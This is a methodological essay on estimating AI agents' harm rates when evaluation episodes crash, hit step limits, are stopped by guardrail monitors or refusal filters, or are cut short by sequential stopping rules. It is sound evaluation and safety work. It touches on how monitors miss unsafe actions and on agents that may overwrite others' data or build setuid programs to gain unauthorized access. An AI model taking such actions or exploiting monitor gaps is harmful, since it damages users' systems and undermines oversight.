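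A filter can also remove an episode after it has ended, by blocking the model that grades it. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used Gemini as a grader, and Gemini's safety layer blocked only about 1.1% of inputs. Where the researchers could link a blocked input to a category, the rate was about 4.8% for nudity and close to zero for gambling. The audit therefore underestimated the kinds of content it was looking for. An agent evaluation could likewise lose its most harmful transcripts while reporting a low overall error rate.

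Some evaluations stop a run when they detect a refusal. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tested security agents, ended a run at the first message that made no tool call and matched a list of apology, inability or policy phrases. A message like "I'm sorry, I can't find that file" might also match, though it isn't a refusal. If careful agents explain their difficulties more often than reckless ones, such a rule removes the safer episodes.

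### The bias can go either way

Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, calculated what the Kaplan–Meier method would estimate from a very large sample when risk and censoring are related. They used five equally common groups with death rates in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5. Censoring rates were higher in the riskier groups in one scenario and in the safer groups in the other. Censoring removed about two thirds of the cases in both. The table converts their survival figures into the probability of the event.

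| True risk | Estimate if riskier groups are censored more | Estimate if safer groups are censored more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.3% | 55.9% |
| 60% | 52.0% | 68.2% |
| 80% | 68.8% | 91.3% |

In an agent evaluation, the estimated harm rate would be too low if crashes mostly ended the episodes of struggling agents, and too high if a refusal detector mostly stopped careful ones.

Slud and Rubinstein found large errors only when censoring was heavy and strongly related to risk. Losing 2% of episodes causes little bias, because even if all of them would have gone on to do harm, the harm rate would rise by only two percentage points. However, the bias is serious when crashes are common or the harm rate itself is around 1%.

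### Monitors in the test and in deployment

As with crashes, a monitor's stops are competing events if customers will run the agent with the same monitor, and censoring if the evaluator added it only to protect the test servers. This censoring is informative because the monitor is designed to stop runs that look dangerous.

How informative a monitor's censoring is depends on the monitor's accuracy. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested *guardrails*, monitors that check each action before the agent carries it out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given a simple guardrail prompt, recognized 48% of the unsafe actions in the test set. A more specialized guardrail built on the same model recognized only 21%. Episodes stopped by an inaccurate monitor may differ little from the others. An excellent monitor would stop nearly all the harmful episodes, leaving almost no data for estimating the risk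 without monitoring.

They also ran 45 everyday desktop tasks with and without a guardrail. Each task had an added hazard. In one, the agent had to clear YouTube history from a browser that also contained history it should keep. When the guardrail blocked an action, it explained why, and the agent could propose another. After three blocked proposals at the same point, the software ended the episode and counted it as unsuccessful.

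| Outcome | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped after blocked proposals | – | 2 (4.4%) |

A developer who will deploy the guardrail should use the 33.3% figure, and one who won't should use 37.8%. The guarded runs alone would underestimate the second figure, because they give 33.3% if the two stopped episodes are counted as safe and 34.9% (15/43) if they are dropped.

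Each task was run with and without the guardrail, so we can see how the two tasks it stopped ended without it. One ended unsafely and the other safely. Adding the unsafe one gives 16/45, or 35.6%, which is still below 37.8%. The remaining difference is one task in which the guardrail's explanation led the agent to a safe solution instead of an unsafe one. Correcting for censoring would not recover that case, because the episode ran to completion. A monitor that gives feedback changes the agent's behaviour as well as ending some runs, so an evaluator who wants to measure the unmonitored risk needs runs without the monitor. These differences amount to one or two tasks and could be due to chance.

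Provider filters raise the same question. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents, counts a provider's refusal as a failure of the whole product, because a customer would meet the same refusal. All 39 refusals it recorded with Claude Opus 5 ended the trial immediately, whereas OpenAI's route retried the refused request. With Claude Fable 5, the vendor's system passes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The episode then continues with a different model, so any later harm is evidence about the product but not about Fable 5 alone.

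*BioDisclose* (2026), which measures whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information, reports results in two ways. Its main analysis scores requests blocked by the filter as no disclosure, which describes the deployed system. A second analysis excludes blocked requests, so it still doesn't show how the model would have answered them.

### Parse errors and step limits on WebShop

Raghu and colleagues show how much the treatment of unfinished runs can matter. They tested whether an agent can accurately forecast its own success, rather than whether it does harm. At each step, the agent stated the probability that it would complete its task. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This score is negative, and better forecasts score closer to zero.

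One of their benchmarks was WebShop, in which an agent looks for products in a simulated online shop. They ran 500 episodes with the model Gemma 4 31B, each limited to 30 steps.

| How the episode ended | Episodes | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with a known outcome | 163 | Scored |
| Reached the 30-step limit | 145 | Administrative censoring |
| Output the software could not parse | 192 | Excluded as informative |

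Their method for censored episodes rests on two assumptions. The first is

T* ⊥ C | X

where ⊥ means "is independent of". T* is the step at which the task's outcome would be settled, C is the step at which an outside rule would stop the run, and X is the task. A fixed limit satisfies this because it is the same however quickly the agent works. The second is

Y ⊥ (C, Δ) | H

where Y is success or failure, Δ records whether the outcome was seen before the stop, and H is everything observed up to that point. Two runs with identical histories must have the same chance of success even if one was stopped and the other was not. The history itself may be a strong sign of failure, but the stop must add nothing to it. Raghu and colleagues judged that parse errors break this rule, and that a monitor which stops failing runs breaks the first one.

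Scoring only the 163 completed episodes gave an average of −0.816. Adding the 145 that reached the limit raised the average by 0.159 (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188), to −0.657. The added episodes averaged 30 steps, compared with about 10 for the completed ones, and probably included harder tasks. Yet the agent was almost equally confident in both groups.

Raghu and colleagues had no outcomes for the 145 unfinished episodes, so they assumed that all of them would have failed. This assumption rewards low forecasts and penalizes high ones, so the higher score doesn't mean that the forecasts were better. The same assumption lowered the score by 2.07 for a different measure of confidence, based on the probabilities the model assigned to the words it generated.

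The assumption also changed how the agent's stated confidence compared with a constant forecast equal to the average success rate. Stated confidence did better, but its advantage shrank once the unfinished episodes were included. When the researchers gave most of the weight to the earliest steps, the constant forecast did better.

Excluding the 192 parse errors avoids treating them as administrative censoring, but it leaves a selected sample, the 62% of episodes without such an error. When Raghu and colleagues added these runs as if a neutral limit had stopped them, the score rose by about another 0.04, so their conclusion didn't depend on the exclusion. But this check assumes the stops were neutral, which is what is in doubt. They say inverse-probability weighting, explained below, suits parse errors and monitor stops, but they did not apply it.

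How runs ended varied greatly between benchmarks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several searches, 458 of 2,000 runs reached the limit and only 13 had parse errors. On Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer service, one of 278 runs reached the limit and 76 ended in tool or environment errors. Treating every unfinished run as administratively censored would therefore be mostly right on HotpotQA but almost entirely wrong on Tau2-Bench.

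### Why the logs cannot settle the question

Kaplan and Meier warned that times and ending codes cannot reveal dependent censoring, and the same is true for crashes. Tsiatis (1975) proved this for competing risks in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. Suppose each episode has two potential times, one at which harm would occur if crashes were impossible and one at which a crash would occur if harm were impossible. The log contains only the earlier time and its type. Even with infinitely many episodes, models with dependent times can reproduce the data as exactly as a model with independent times, yet imply a different risk of harm without crashes.

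His example shows how large the error can be. In agent terms, let the probability that an episode would avoid harm until time t₁ and avoid a crash until time t₂ be

exp(−0.1 t₁ − 0.2 t₂ − 0.02 t₁t₂)

The last term makes the two times dependent. If crashes were impossible, the true probability of harm by time 10 would be 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 1 − e⁻², or 86%, even from perfect data. The independent model would fit every observed harm and crash, so its good fit is not evidence that the two times are independent.

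*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which data on each case's characteristics overcome Tsiatis's result, but only for particular kinds of statistical model. Agent evaluators usually know much more about a crashed episode than medical researchers know about a patient who stops attending appointments, because a transcript records nearly everything the agent saw and did before the crash.

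### Weighting the episodes that survive

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting uses that information to make each surviving episode also represent similar ones that crashed. Suppose an evaluator runs 400 episodes, and the agent has done no harm in any of them by step 10. In 200 episodes the agent is *looping* (repeating failed actions), and in the other 200 it is calm. At step 10, the test server crashes in 50% of the looping episodes and 10% of the calm ones. Among the episodes that continue to the step limit, the agent does harm in 40% of the looping ones and 5% of the calm ones.

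| | Looping | Calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Crashed at step 10 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Survived | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| Harms among survivors | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| Weight per survivor | 2 | 1.11 | |
| Weighted harms | 80 | 10 | 90 |

If the crashed episodes would have had the same risk as episodes of the same type that didn't crash, there would have been 80 harms among the looping episodes and 10 among the calm ones without crashes, so the true risk is 90/400, or 22.5%. Counting crashes as safe gives 49/400, or 12.25%. Dropping them gives 49/280, or 17.5%, which is still too low because the remaining episodes include too few looping ones.

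Each episode that doesn't crash is weighted by one divided by its probability of not crashing. For a looping episode that probability is 0.5, so each one that doesn't crash has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and counts for itself and one that crashed. A calm episode that doesn't crash has a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11. The weighted number of harms is 40 × 2 + 9 × 1.11 = 90, and dividing by 400 gives the correct 22.5%.

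Reversing the crash rates reverses the bias from dropping crashed episodes. If 10% of the looping episodes and 50% of the calm ones crashed, the 280 remaining episodes would include 72 looping and 5 calm episodes with harm. Dropping the crashed episodes would then give an estimated risk of 77/280, or 27.5%, although the true risk is still 22.5%. Weighting would again give 22.5%.

In real logs, crashes occur at many different steps. The analyst fits a regression for the hazard of a crash, c, using the one-row-per-step data described earlier and features recorded before each step, such as the number of repeated actions, the size of the context or recent tool errors. An episode that has come through steps 1 to t without a crash has the weight

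w(t) = 1 / [(1 − c(1)) × (1 − c(2)) × … × (1 − c(t))]

The sums of these weights replace the plain counts of harms and episodes at risk in the Aalen–Johansen formula. Completions are still treated as competing events and don't need this kind of weight.

The method fails if the log doesn't record which episodes were looping. The analyst would then know only that 280 of 400 episodes survived, and would give every survivor the same weight, 1/0.7 = 1.43. The 49 harms would count as 70, and the estimate would be 17.5%, the same as if the analyst had dropped the crashed episodes. If a detector flagged 80% of looping episodes, whether or not they crashed, and raised no false alarms, it would correct part of the bias and the estimate would be 21.1%.

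Even a perfect record of looping may not remove the bias. Suppose the episodes with the most severe looping crashed, and 60% of them would have done harm, compared with 40% of the looping episodes that didn't crash. The true risk would then be 27.5%, but the observed data would be the same and the weighted estimate would remain 22.5%. Tsiatis's problem therefore recurs within each group, and the analyst has to argue that the recorded features capture whatever links crashes to harm.

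Weighting also needs enough surviving episodes of each type. If 98% of the looping episodes crashed, four would survive with a weight of 50 each. One more harm among those four would raise the overall estimate by 12.5 percentage points. If all the looping episodes crashed, weighting could not help, because there would be no data on what looping agents do after step 10. Evaluators should therefore report the largest weights beside the estimate.

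An analyst can instead calculate the harm rate in each group and average the rates in proportion to group size, which here gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. This method requires a good model of harm, while weighting requires a good model of crashes. *Doubly robust* methods combine the two and remain accurate in large samples if either model is right, but they also need the relevant features to be in the log.

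### Worst-case bounds and sensitivity analysis

When the log lacks the necessary features, the analyst can still calculate how wrong the estimate could be. In the example, 120 episodes crashed. The risk is 49/400, or 12.25%, if none of them would have gone on to do harm, and (49 + 120)/400, or 42.25%, if all of them would have. These bounds hold whatever caused the crashes, and they differ by 30 percentage points because 30% of the episodes crashed.

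Peterson published bounds of this kind for competing risks in 1976. Here, they imply that the risk of harm by step K if no errors occurred is at least the observed cumulative incidence of harm, F(K), and at most F(K) plus the cumulative incidence of errors. The earlier example agent had a 10.7% incidence of harm and a 10.7% incidence of errors by step 15, so its risk without errors is between 10.7% and 21.4%. The earlier estimate of 11.4%, which assumed independent errors, is near the bottom of that range.

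Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful, because it's unlikely that every crashed agent would have done harm. Sensitivity analysis narrows them by limiting how much the crashed episodes could differ from the rest. Slud and Rubinstein measure this difference with ρ, the ratio of the hazard after censoring to the hazard at the same time in cases still under observation. Their estimate is the Kaplan–Meier estimate when ρ is 1, and one of Peterson's two bounds when ρ is 0 or infinite.

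They applied this to 167 men with prostate cancer who had died of cardiovascular causes, treating a heart attack as the event and a stroke or pulmonary embolism as censoring. At 51 months, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival was 31%, and Peterson's bounds were 17% and 43%. If ρ was between one half and two, the bounds narrowed to 26% and 36%.

A simpler version for our 400 episodes compares the overall risk in the crashed episodes with the 17.5% observed in the survivors.

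| Risk in crashed episodes relative to survivors | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.25% |
| Half | 14.9% |
| Equal | 17.5% |
| Double | 22.75% |
| Certain harm | 42.25% |

In this example, 41 of the 120 crashed episodes (34.2%) would have caused harm if they had not crashed, which is 1.95 times the survivors' rate. Assuming that the crashed episodes' rate is between half and double the survivors' rate would give a range that just includes the true overall rate of 22.5%. A real analyst would not know the crashed episodes' rate, and would have to justify the assumption from transcripts or from other runs in which similar agents did not crash.

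The calculation can also start from a release threshold. Suppose a developer will release the agent only if its harm rate is below 20%, which means fewer than 80 harms in 400 episodes. The surviving episodes had 49 harms, so 31 harms among the 120 crashed episodes would be enough to reach the threshold. That is a rate of 26%, about one and a half times the survivors' rate. Since most of the crashed agents had been looping, the developer should not rely on the 17.5% estimate from the survivors.

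Bounds are also useful for interpreting trends. *Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer* examines why cancer mortality in the United States was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s, while cardiovascular mortality fell sharply. If the same people are often at risk of both, fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease leave more people who may later die of cancer, which could hide progress against cancer. Similarly, if a developer fixes a bug that used to crash looping episodes, the measured harm rate may rise even though the agent is no more dangerous.

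### Resuming crashed episodes

An agent evaluator can often save the state of a stopped episode, restart it from that point and observe what happens next. Clinical trial statisticians have to estimate this for patients who leave a trial, because a patient can't be returned to the day they left. Repeating the continuation several times gives a probability of harm for each stopped episode rather than one outcome.

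To study task success on HotpotQA, Raghu and colleagues took 100 runs that had reached the limit of seven steps and continued each up to ten times. They kept 87 runs that had at least five usable continuations. On average, the continuations succeeded 24% of the time, with a 95% interval from 15% to 33%. In 68% of the runs no continuation succeeded, but in 23% more than half did. Assuming that every unfinished run would fail was therefore wrong for a substantial minority.

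Using the measured probabilities instead of that assumption lowered the average forecast score from −0.469 to −0.574, so the assumption had made the agent's forecasts look better than they were. The WebShop analysis made the same assumption without a similar check, so its improvement of 0.159 is probably too large.

Evaluators don't need to resume every crashed episode. In the example with 120 crashes, they could choose 40 at random. If 14 of these went on to do harm, the estimated rate among all crashed episodes would be 35%, and the overall harm rate would be (49 + 0.35 × 120)/400, or 22.75%. With one continuation per episode, resuming only 40 would add a standard error of about two percentage points. This estimate is much more informative than the 30-point range between the worst-case bounds, and the method works even if nobody recorded which agents were looping.

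But resuming a run restores only what was saved. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, Inspect can save an agent's messages, its event history and the files in chosen folders. It doesn't save running programs, open connections or effects outside the test environment. METR's *Checkpointing & resume* describes a similar feature in Hawk, METR's system for running evaluations. Hawk saves files from the test environment only if the task or the evaluator lists them. Otherwise, a resumed agent's history would show it creating files that no longer exist.

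In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of missing state. They selected 50 command-line tasks that an agent had solved without interruption, crashed each run once at a random point and tried three ways of recovering. They tested each method both by replaying the agent's recorded actions and by letting a live model continue.

| Method | Solved in replay | Solved by a live model |
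|---|---|---|
| Restart from the beginning | 100% | 100% |
| Restore conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Restore conversation only | 6% | 28% |

The live model could sometimes repair the damage when only the conversation had survived. With files restored as well, it did worse than the replay. Wu and colleagues explain that an agent may notice missing state and try to fix it in ways that disrupt the run further. The results measure success rates, but such repairs could also affect harm. For example, an agent that finds its database gone might overwrite someone else's while rebuilding it. Wu and colleagues' own system, which also saves running programs when a step has changed them, recovered every run correctly.

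Some episodes may be impossible to resume, and these can also be riskier than the rest. For security, Inspect refuses to restore certain special files, including setuid programs, which run with their owner's privileges instead of the user's. If an agent builds one in a saved folder, its episode can't be resumed. In a hacking test, an agent may build such a program as part of gaining unauthorized access, so the missing episodes could include some of the most harmful.

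Resuming also restarts the agent from the last save, and it may act differently the second time. By default, Inspect saves every 500,000 tokens and Hawk every ten minutes. If the agent deleted a colleague's files after the last save and the run then crashed, the resumed agent might not delete them again. The evaluator should still count any harm in the abandoned steps, because it happened before the crash. METR also allows the evaluator to change token and time limits when resuming, so resumed episodes may have different limits from the others.

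Restarting from the beginning avoids missing state, but it can bring back the original bias. If looping in our example depends only on the task, with half of the tasks always causing it, rerunning each crashed episode until it finishes without crashing would give the correct 22.5%, because every task would eventually contribute one complete run. But if every run has a 50% chance of looping, whatever the task, a looping run that crashes might be replaced by a calm one. Calm runs would then be overrepresented in the results because they crash less often, and the final harm rate would be 17.5%, the same as from dropping the crashes.

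UK AISI gives a similar warning about Inspect's option to retry failed runs, and advises evaluators to check whether retried runs have different results from the rest. A difference doesn't prove that retrying caused bias, since hard tasks may both crash more and lead to more harm. Comparing first attempts with retries of the same task would be more informative. If the saved state is complete, resuming from just before the crash avoids bias from retrying, because an agent that was looping will still be looping.

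## Stopping rules that respond to the results

Evaluators sometimes deliberately stop an episode because of what happens in it, for example at the first harm. They may also stop the whole evaluation because of the results so far, for example after the first harmful episode or after 300 clean ones. Stopping individual episodes causes little bias if the analyst adds up harms and steps correctly, but stopping the evaluation can bias the reported rate even when the log of every episode is complete.

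### Ending an episode in response to its events

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing harm at each step, and the evaluation stops each episode at the first harm. One episode in ten ends at step 1, with one harm in one step, a rate of 100%. Another 9% end at step 2 with a rate of 50%, and 8.1% end at step 3 with a rate of 33%. Across all episodes, the per-episode rates average 25.6%. Total harms divided by total steps approaches the correct 10% as episodes accumulate, because each episode contains one harm and lasts ten steps on average.

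Wald proved the general result as part of his work on sequential analysis. In the form given by *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it is

E[X₁ + X₂ + … + X_τ] = E[τ] × μ

Here E means the average over many episodes, Xₜ is 1 if harm occurs at step t and 0 otherwise, μ is the hazard, and τ is the step at which the episode stops. The steps must be independent and have the same hazard, and the average episode length must be finite. The running example fits, since its 107 harms in 10,700 steps give the correct hazard of 1% even though the episodes ended in four different ways.

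The decision to stop at a step must also depend only on what has happened up to that step. An analyst who trims finished transcripts breaks this condition. Suppose the agent with the 10% hazard always runs for 20 steps and continues after each harm, so an episode contains two harms on average. If the analyst cuts each transcript after its last harm, the average length falls to 12.1 steps and the apparent hazard rises to 16.5%.

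Real agents don't have a constant hazard. Aalen's work on counting processes in the 1970s, which Per Kragh Andersen and colleagues developed into a standard textbook in 1993, covers hazards that change with the history of the episode. Let N(t) be the number of harms by step t, and let A(t) be the accumulated hazard, the sum of the hazards at steps 1 to t, each calculated from everything that happened before that step. The difference

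M(t) = N(t) − A(t)

is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected change at every step is zero. It behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and no rule for leaving a fair game can make it profitable on average. The optional stopping theorem makes this precise. If the rule does not look ahead and the episode has a maximum length, which a step limit guarantees, then E[M(τ)] = 0 and therefore

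E[N(τ)] = E[A(τ)]

Expected harms equal expected accumulated hazard wherever the episode stops, provided the hazard takes account of whatever triggers the stop. Suppose 1,000 episodes run for 20 steps each and continue after any harm. For the first ten steps, every episode has a hazard of 1% per step. Half then start looping, which raises their hazard to 5%. The full runs contain 400 harms in 20,000 steps, or 2% per step. If a rule instead ends every looping episode after step 10, the remaining 15,000 steps contain 150 harms, or 1% per step.

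A model with separate hazards for calm and looping steps correctly predicts 150 harms under the rule and 400 without it. A model with a single hazard of 2% predicts 300 harms under the rule, twice the true number. As with monitor stops, the 1% rate measured under the rule does not apply to a product that lets the agent keep looping.

### Testing until the first harmful episode

A team might run episodes until one contains a harm, then report that the agent did harm in one of N episodes. If the true rate is 1%, the average value of 1/N is

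(0.01/0.99) × ln(100) = 4.7%

The first harm comes after 100 episodes on average, but it often comes much sooner. About one team in ten would see it within 11 episodes and report a rate of 9% or more. Half would see it within 69. A team that sees it at the 69th episode should report the exact 95% interval, 0.04% to 5.3%, as well as the rate.

Continuing to a later harm allows a simple correction. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, showed that if sampling stops at the r-th event, after n observations, an unbiased estimate of the rate is

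(r − 1) / (n − 1)

The last episode is always harmful because of how the team chose to stop, so the formula leaves it out. To see why the average is exactly right, start from the probability that the r-th harm occurs in episode n when the true rate is p:

C(n − 1, r − 1) pʳ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying by (r − 1)/(n − 1) turns C(n − 1, r − 1) into C(n − 2, r − 2). The result is p times the probability that the (r − 1)-th harm occurs in episode n − 1. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all n, so the average of (r − 1)/(n − 1) is p.

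With r = 1, the formula gives zero whatever the true rate, except that it is undefined if the first episode is harmful. So the team needs to choose an r of at least 2 before it starts. The table shows the averages when the true rate is 1%.

| Stop at harm number | Average of r/n | Average of (r − 1)/(n − 1) | Average episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | – | 100 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 200 |
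| 5 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 500 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1,000 |

If the fifth harm comes in the 400th episode, the raw rate is 1.25% and the corrected rate is 4/399, or 1.0%. Haldane's approximate variance gives a standard error of 0.56 percentage points, so an unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. This design lets the evaluator set the number of harms, which largely determines the relative precision, whereas a fixed number of episodes might contain too few. Fisheries scientists have the same problem with rare species, and an appendix to the National Academies' *Data and Management Strategies for Recreational Fisheries with Annual Catch Limits* (2021) describes Haldane's method.

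The correction also applies to the per-step harm rate when the hazard is constant and every episode stops at its first harm. If ten episodes produced ten harms in 100 steps, the corrected estimate would be 9/99, or 9.1%, instead of 10%.

### Looking repeatedly at accumulating results

Most evaluators check the results from time to time and stop when the evidence looks convincing, rather than at the first harm. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time if the analyst applies it once, and every further look adds another chance of error. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how fast the chance of at least one false positive grows for normally distributed data with equally spaced looks.

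| Looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% |

The rate eventually reaches 100% if the looks never end.

In a safety evaluation, the serious error is to pass a dangerous agent. Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent's harm rate is below 1%. If no harms occur, the ordinary test is significant at the 5% level after 299 episodes, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If one harm occurs, the developer can extend the evaluation to 473 episodes, and the result will be significant if there are no more harms. With two harms in total, 628 episodes would be enough for significance.

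An agent with a harm rate of exactly 1% passes at 299 episodes with probability 5.0%, at 473 with probability 2.6% and at 628 with probability 1.8%. A developer willing to extend the evaluation twice therefore has a 9.3% chance of passing this agent, but the final report would give a p-value below 5%. A reader who saw only "two harms in 628 episodes" could not tell that the evaluation had been extended.

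Clinical trials usually deal with this by planning when to look at the results. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes the *alpha spending* approach, which divides the permitted 5% error among the looks. In the crudest version, three looks would get 1.67% each, and the developer would need 408 clean episodes instead of 299 to pass at the first look.

### Clinical trials that stopped early for benefit

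Controlling false positives does not guarantee an accurate estimate. A trial that stops because a drug looks very effective has often stopped when chance exaggerated the effect. To measure this exaggeration, *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that addressed the same 63 questions but had not stopped early. Reviewers who couldn't see the results decided which trials matched.

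Across 63 questions, the relative risk in trials stopped early was on average 0.71 times the relative risk in other trials of the same question, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If the other trials found that a treatment reduced risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically find a reduction of about 43%. For 39 of the questions, the other trials showed no significant benefit when pooled. The largest differences came from stopped trials with fewer than 500 outcome events. Having a formal stopping rule made no detectable difference after adjustment for the number of events.

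Several statisticians objected in letters to the journal. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, pointed out that the trials had been grouped by their results. Sorting trials this way will produce a difference between the groups even if the full set is unbiased. In the same exchange, Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that averages over all trials are sound and that leaving out the stopped ones would create bias. Bassler's team replied that the stopped trials still exaggerated the effect, with a ratio of 0.85, when the comparison group included them.

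Both sides can be right, as a small agent evaluation shows. Suppose many teams test an agent whose true harm rate is 1%. Each team runs 100 episodes, stops if it sees no harms, and otherwise runs another 100.

| Quantity | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Average report from teams that stop at 100 | 0% |
| Average report from teams that continue to 200 | 1.29% |
| Average of all the reports | 0.82% |
| All harms divided by all episodes | 1.00% |

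The 37% of teams that stop early all report a rate that is far too low. Bassler and colleagues measured the same kind of bias in the opposite direction. Pooling every team's counts gives the correct rate, as the critics argued and as follows from Wald's identity. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early for reasons of futility* similarly reports that the bias over all trials is often small, but that trials that stop for futility can substantially underestimate the effect. A developer deciding whether to release one agent usually has a single evaluation, so the bias in evaluations that stopped early is the relevant one.

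Pooling works in this example because every team tests the same agent on the same mixture of tasks. Pooling can fail when a rule stops some tasks sooner than others. Inspect lets evaluators skip runs based on earlier results, and one use listed in UK AISI's *Early Stopping* is to skip a task's remaining repeats after consistent results. Suppose half of the tasks never lead to harm and the other half lead to harm in 20% of runs, so the true average rate of harm is 10%. The evaluator plans ten repeats of each task but stops after three if all three had the same outcome.

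Averaging the tasks' harm rates gives 6.6%, because about half of the risky tasks start with three clean runs and the evaluator records their rate as zero. Dividing all harms by all runs gives 13.6%, because the risky tasks that show a harm get ten runs while the safe ones get three. Using only the first three runs of every task gives an unbiased estimate of 10%, because the stopping rule doesn't affect those runs, but it ignores the later ones.

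### Whether the stopping rule should matter

Many Bayesian statisticians reject the idea that an estimate should depend on why the data collection ended. Suppose an evaluation ran 400 episodes and the only harm was in the last one. One team had planned to run exactly 400 episodes. Another had planned to run until the first harm. The *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data for each possible harm rate p, is

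- fixed number of episodes: 400 × p(1 − p)³⁹⁹
- stop at the first harm: p(1 − p)³⁹⁹

The two likelihoods differ only by the factor 400, which doesn't involve p. A Bayesian multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate was beforehand, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. This rescaling cancels the factor. With a prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, both teams conclude that there is a 91% probability that the rate is below 1%.

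The result of a significance test can depend on when a team planned to stop. Suppose two teams each see 399 episodes without a harm and then a harm in the 400th. One team had planned to run 400 episodes, and the other had planned to stop at the first harm. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of at most one harm in 400 episodes would be 9.0%, so the first team cannot reject that rate at the 5% level. The probability of getting through 399 episodes without a harm would be 1.8%, so the second team can. Bayesians object that this makes the conclusion depend on a team's private intention about when to stop.

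Frequentists answer that a test has to control how often its user will be wrong, and that the stopping plan affects this. A Bayesian developer might use the same flat prior and pass the agent as soon as the probability that its harm rate is below 1% reaches 95%. That happens after 298 clean episodes, after 472 with one harm, or after 627 with two, which are almost exactly the points at which the agent passed the ordinary test. An agent with a true rate of 1% would again have about a 9% chance of passing by the third point, and would be certain to pass eventually if the developer kept running episodes indefinitely.

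A Bayesian can accept this calculation and still defend the 95%. If the harm rates of the agents under test followed the prior, at least 95% of the agents that the developer passed would have rates below 1%, however often the developer checked the results. The dispute is about whether a guarantee should hold on average over a prior or for every possible harm rate. The second guarantee is safer when a developer tests its own agent, because nobody knows the true distribution of harm rates and the developer has a motive to stop when the results look favourable. The Bayesian argument also assumes that the evaluator reports all the data and that the decision to stop did not depend on any other information about the harm rate.

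*Knowing When to Stop: Bayesian Optimal Stopping for LLM Evaluations* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a Bayesian stopping tool built by UK AISI. It stops sampling when the credible interval, the range that probably contains the true score, becomes narrow enough or stops shrinking. A rule based on precision leaves less room for abuse than one that waits for a favourable result. In nine test settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, optstop would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97%. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

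Those savings don't carry over directly to harm rates. The tests used a target interval five percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 2%. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that stopping is most dangerous when the event is rare, since the purpose of the test may be to find a single rare success. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the tool therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. Pilditch checked this safeguard separately because the lowest score in the nine settings was about 5%.

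### A test that stays valid whenever one looks

Statisticians have also developed tests whose error guarantee holds for every harm rate and every stopping rule. These tests work by *betting*. For example, a hypothetical gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the agent's harm rate is 1% or more. Each clean episode multiplies the stake by 1/(1 − 0.01), or about 1.0101, and a harmful episode reduces it to zero.

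If the true rate is p, the expected multiplier is (1 − p)/0.99. This is 1 at a rate of 1% and less than 1 at any higher rate, so the gambler cannot expect to profit if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the stake reaches 20. The expected final stake is at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. This bound is *Ville's inequality*, which follows from the same optional stopping argument as before.

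The stake after n clean episodes is 1/0.99ⁿ, which first exceeds 20 at n = 299. So 299 clean episodes reject a harm rate of 1% or more at the 5% level, no matter when or how often the evaluator checks the results. The ordinary test also needs 299, but here extending the evaluation after a harm doesn't help the developer, because the gambler has no money left to bet.

With a less aggressive bet, the gambler keeps part of the stake after a harmful episode. The gambler can bet that the true rate is 0.2% rather than 1%. Each episode then multiplies the stake by the probability of its outcome if the rate is 0.2%, divided by the probability if the rate is 1%. A clean episode multiplies the stake by 0.998/0.99, or 1.0081, and a harmful one by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. The expected multiplier at a true rate of 1% is still exactly 1.

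| Harms so far | Ordinary test, 5% at each look | All-or-nothing bet | Bet on 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 episodes | 299 episodes | 373 episodes |
| 1 | 473 episodes | never | 574 episodes |
| 2 | 628 episodes | never | 775 episodes |

The last column shows how many episodes the test requires if the evaluator is to be able to continue. Each harm adds about 200 clean episodes to the requirement, but the chance of ever passing an agent with a 1% harm rate stays below 5%, while for the ordinary test it has already reached 9.3% by the third row. The evaluator must fix the size of each bet before seeing that episode's result.

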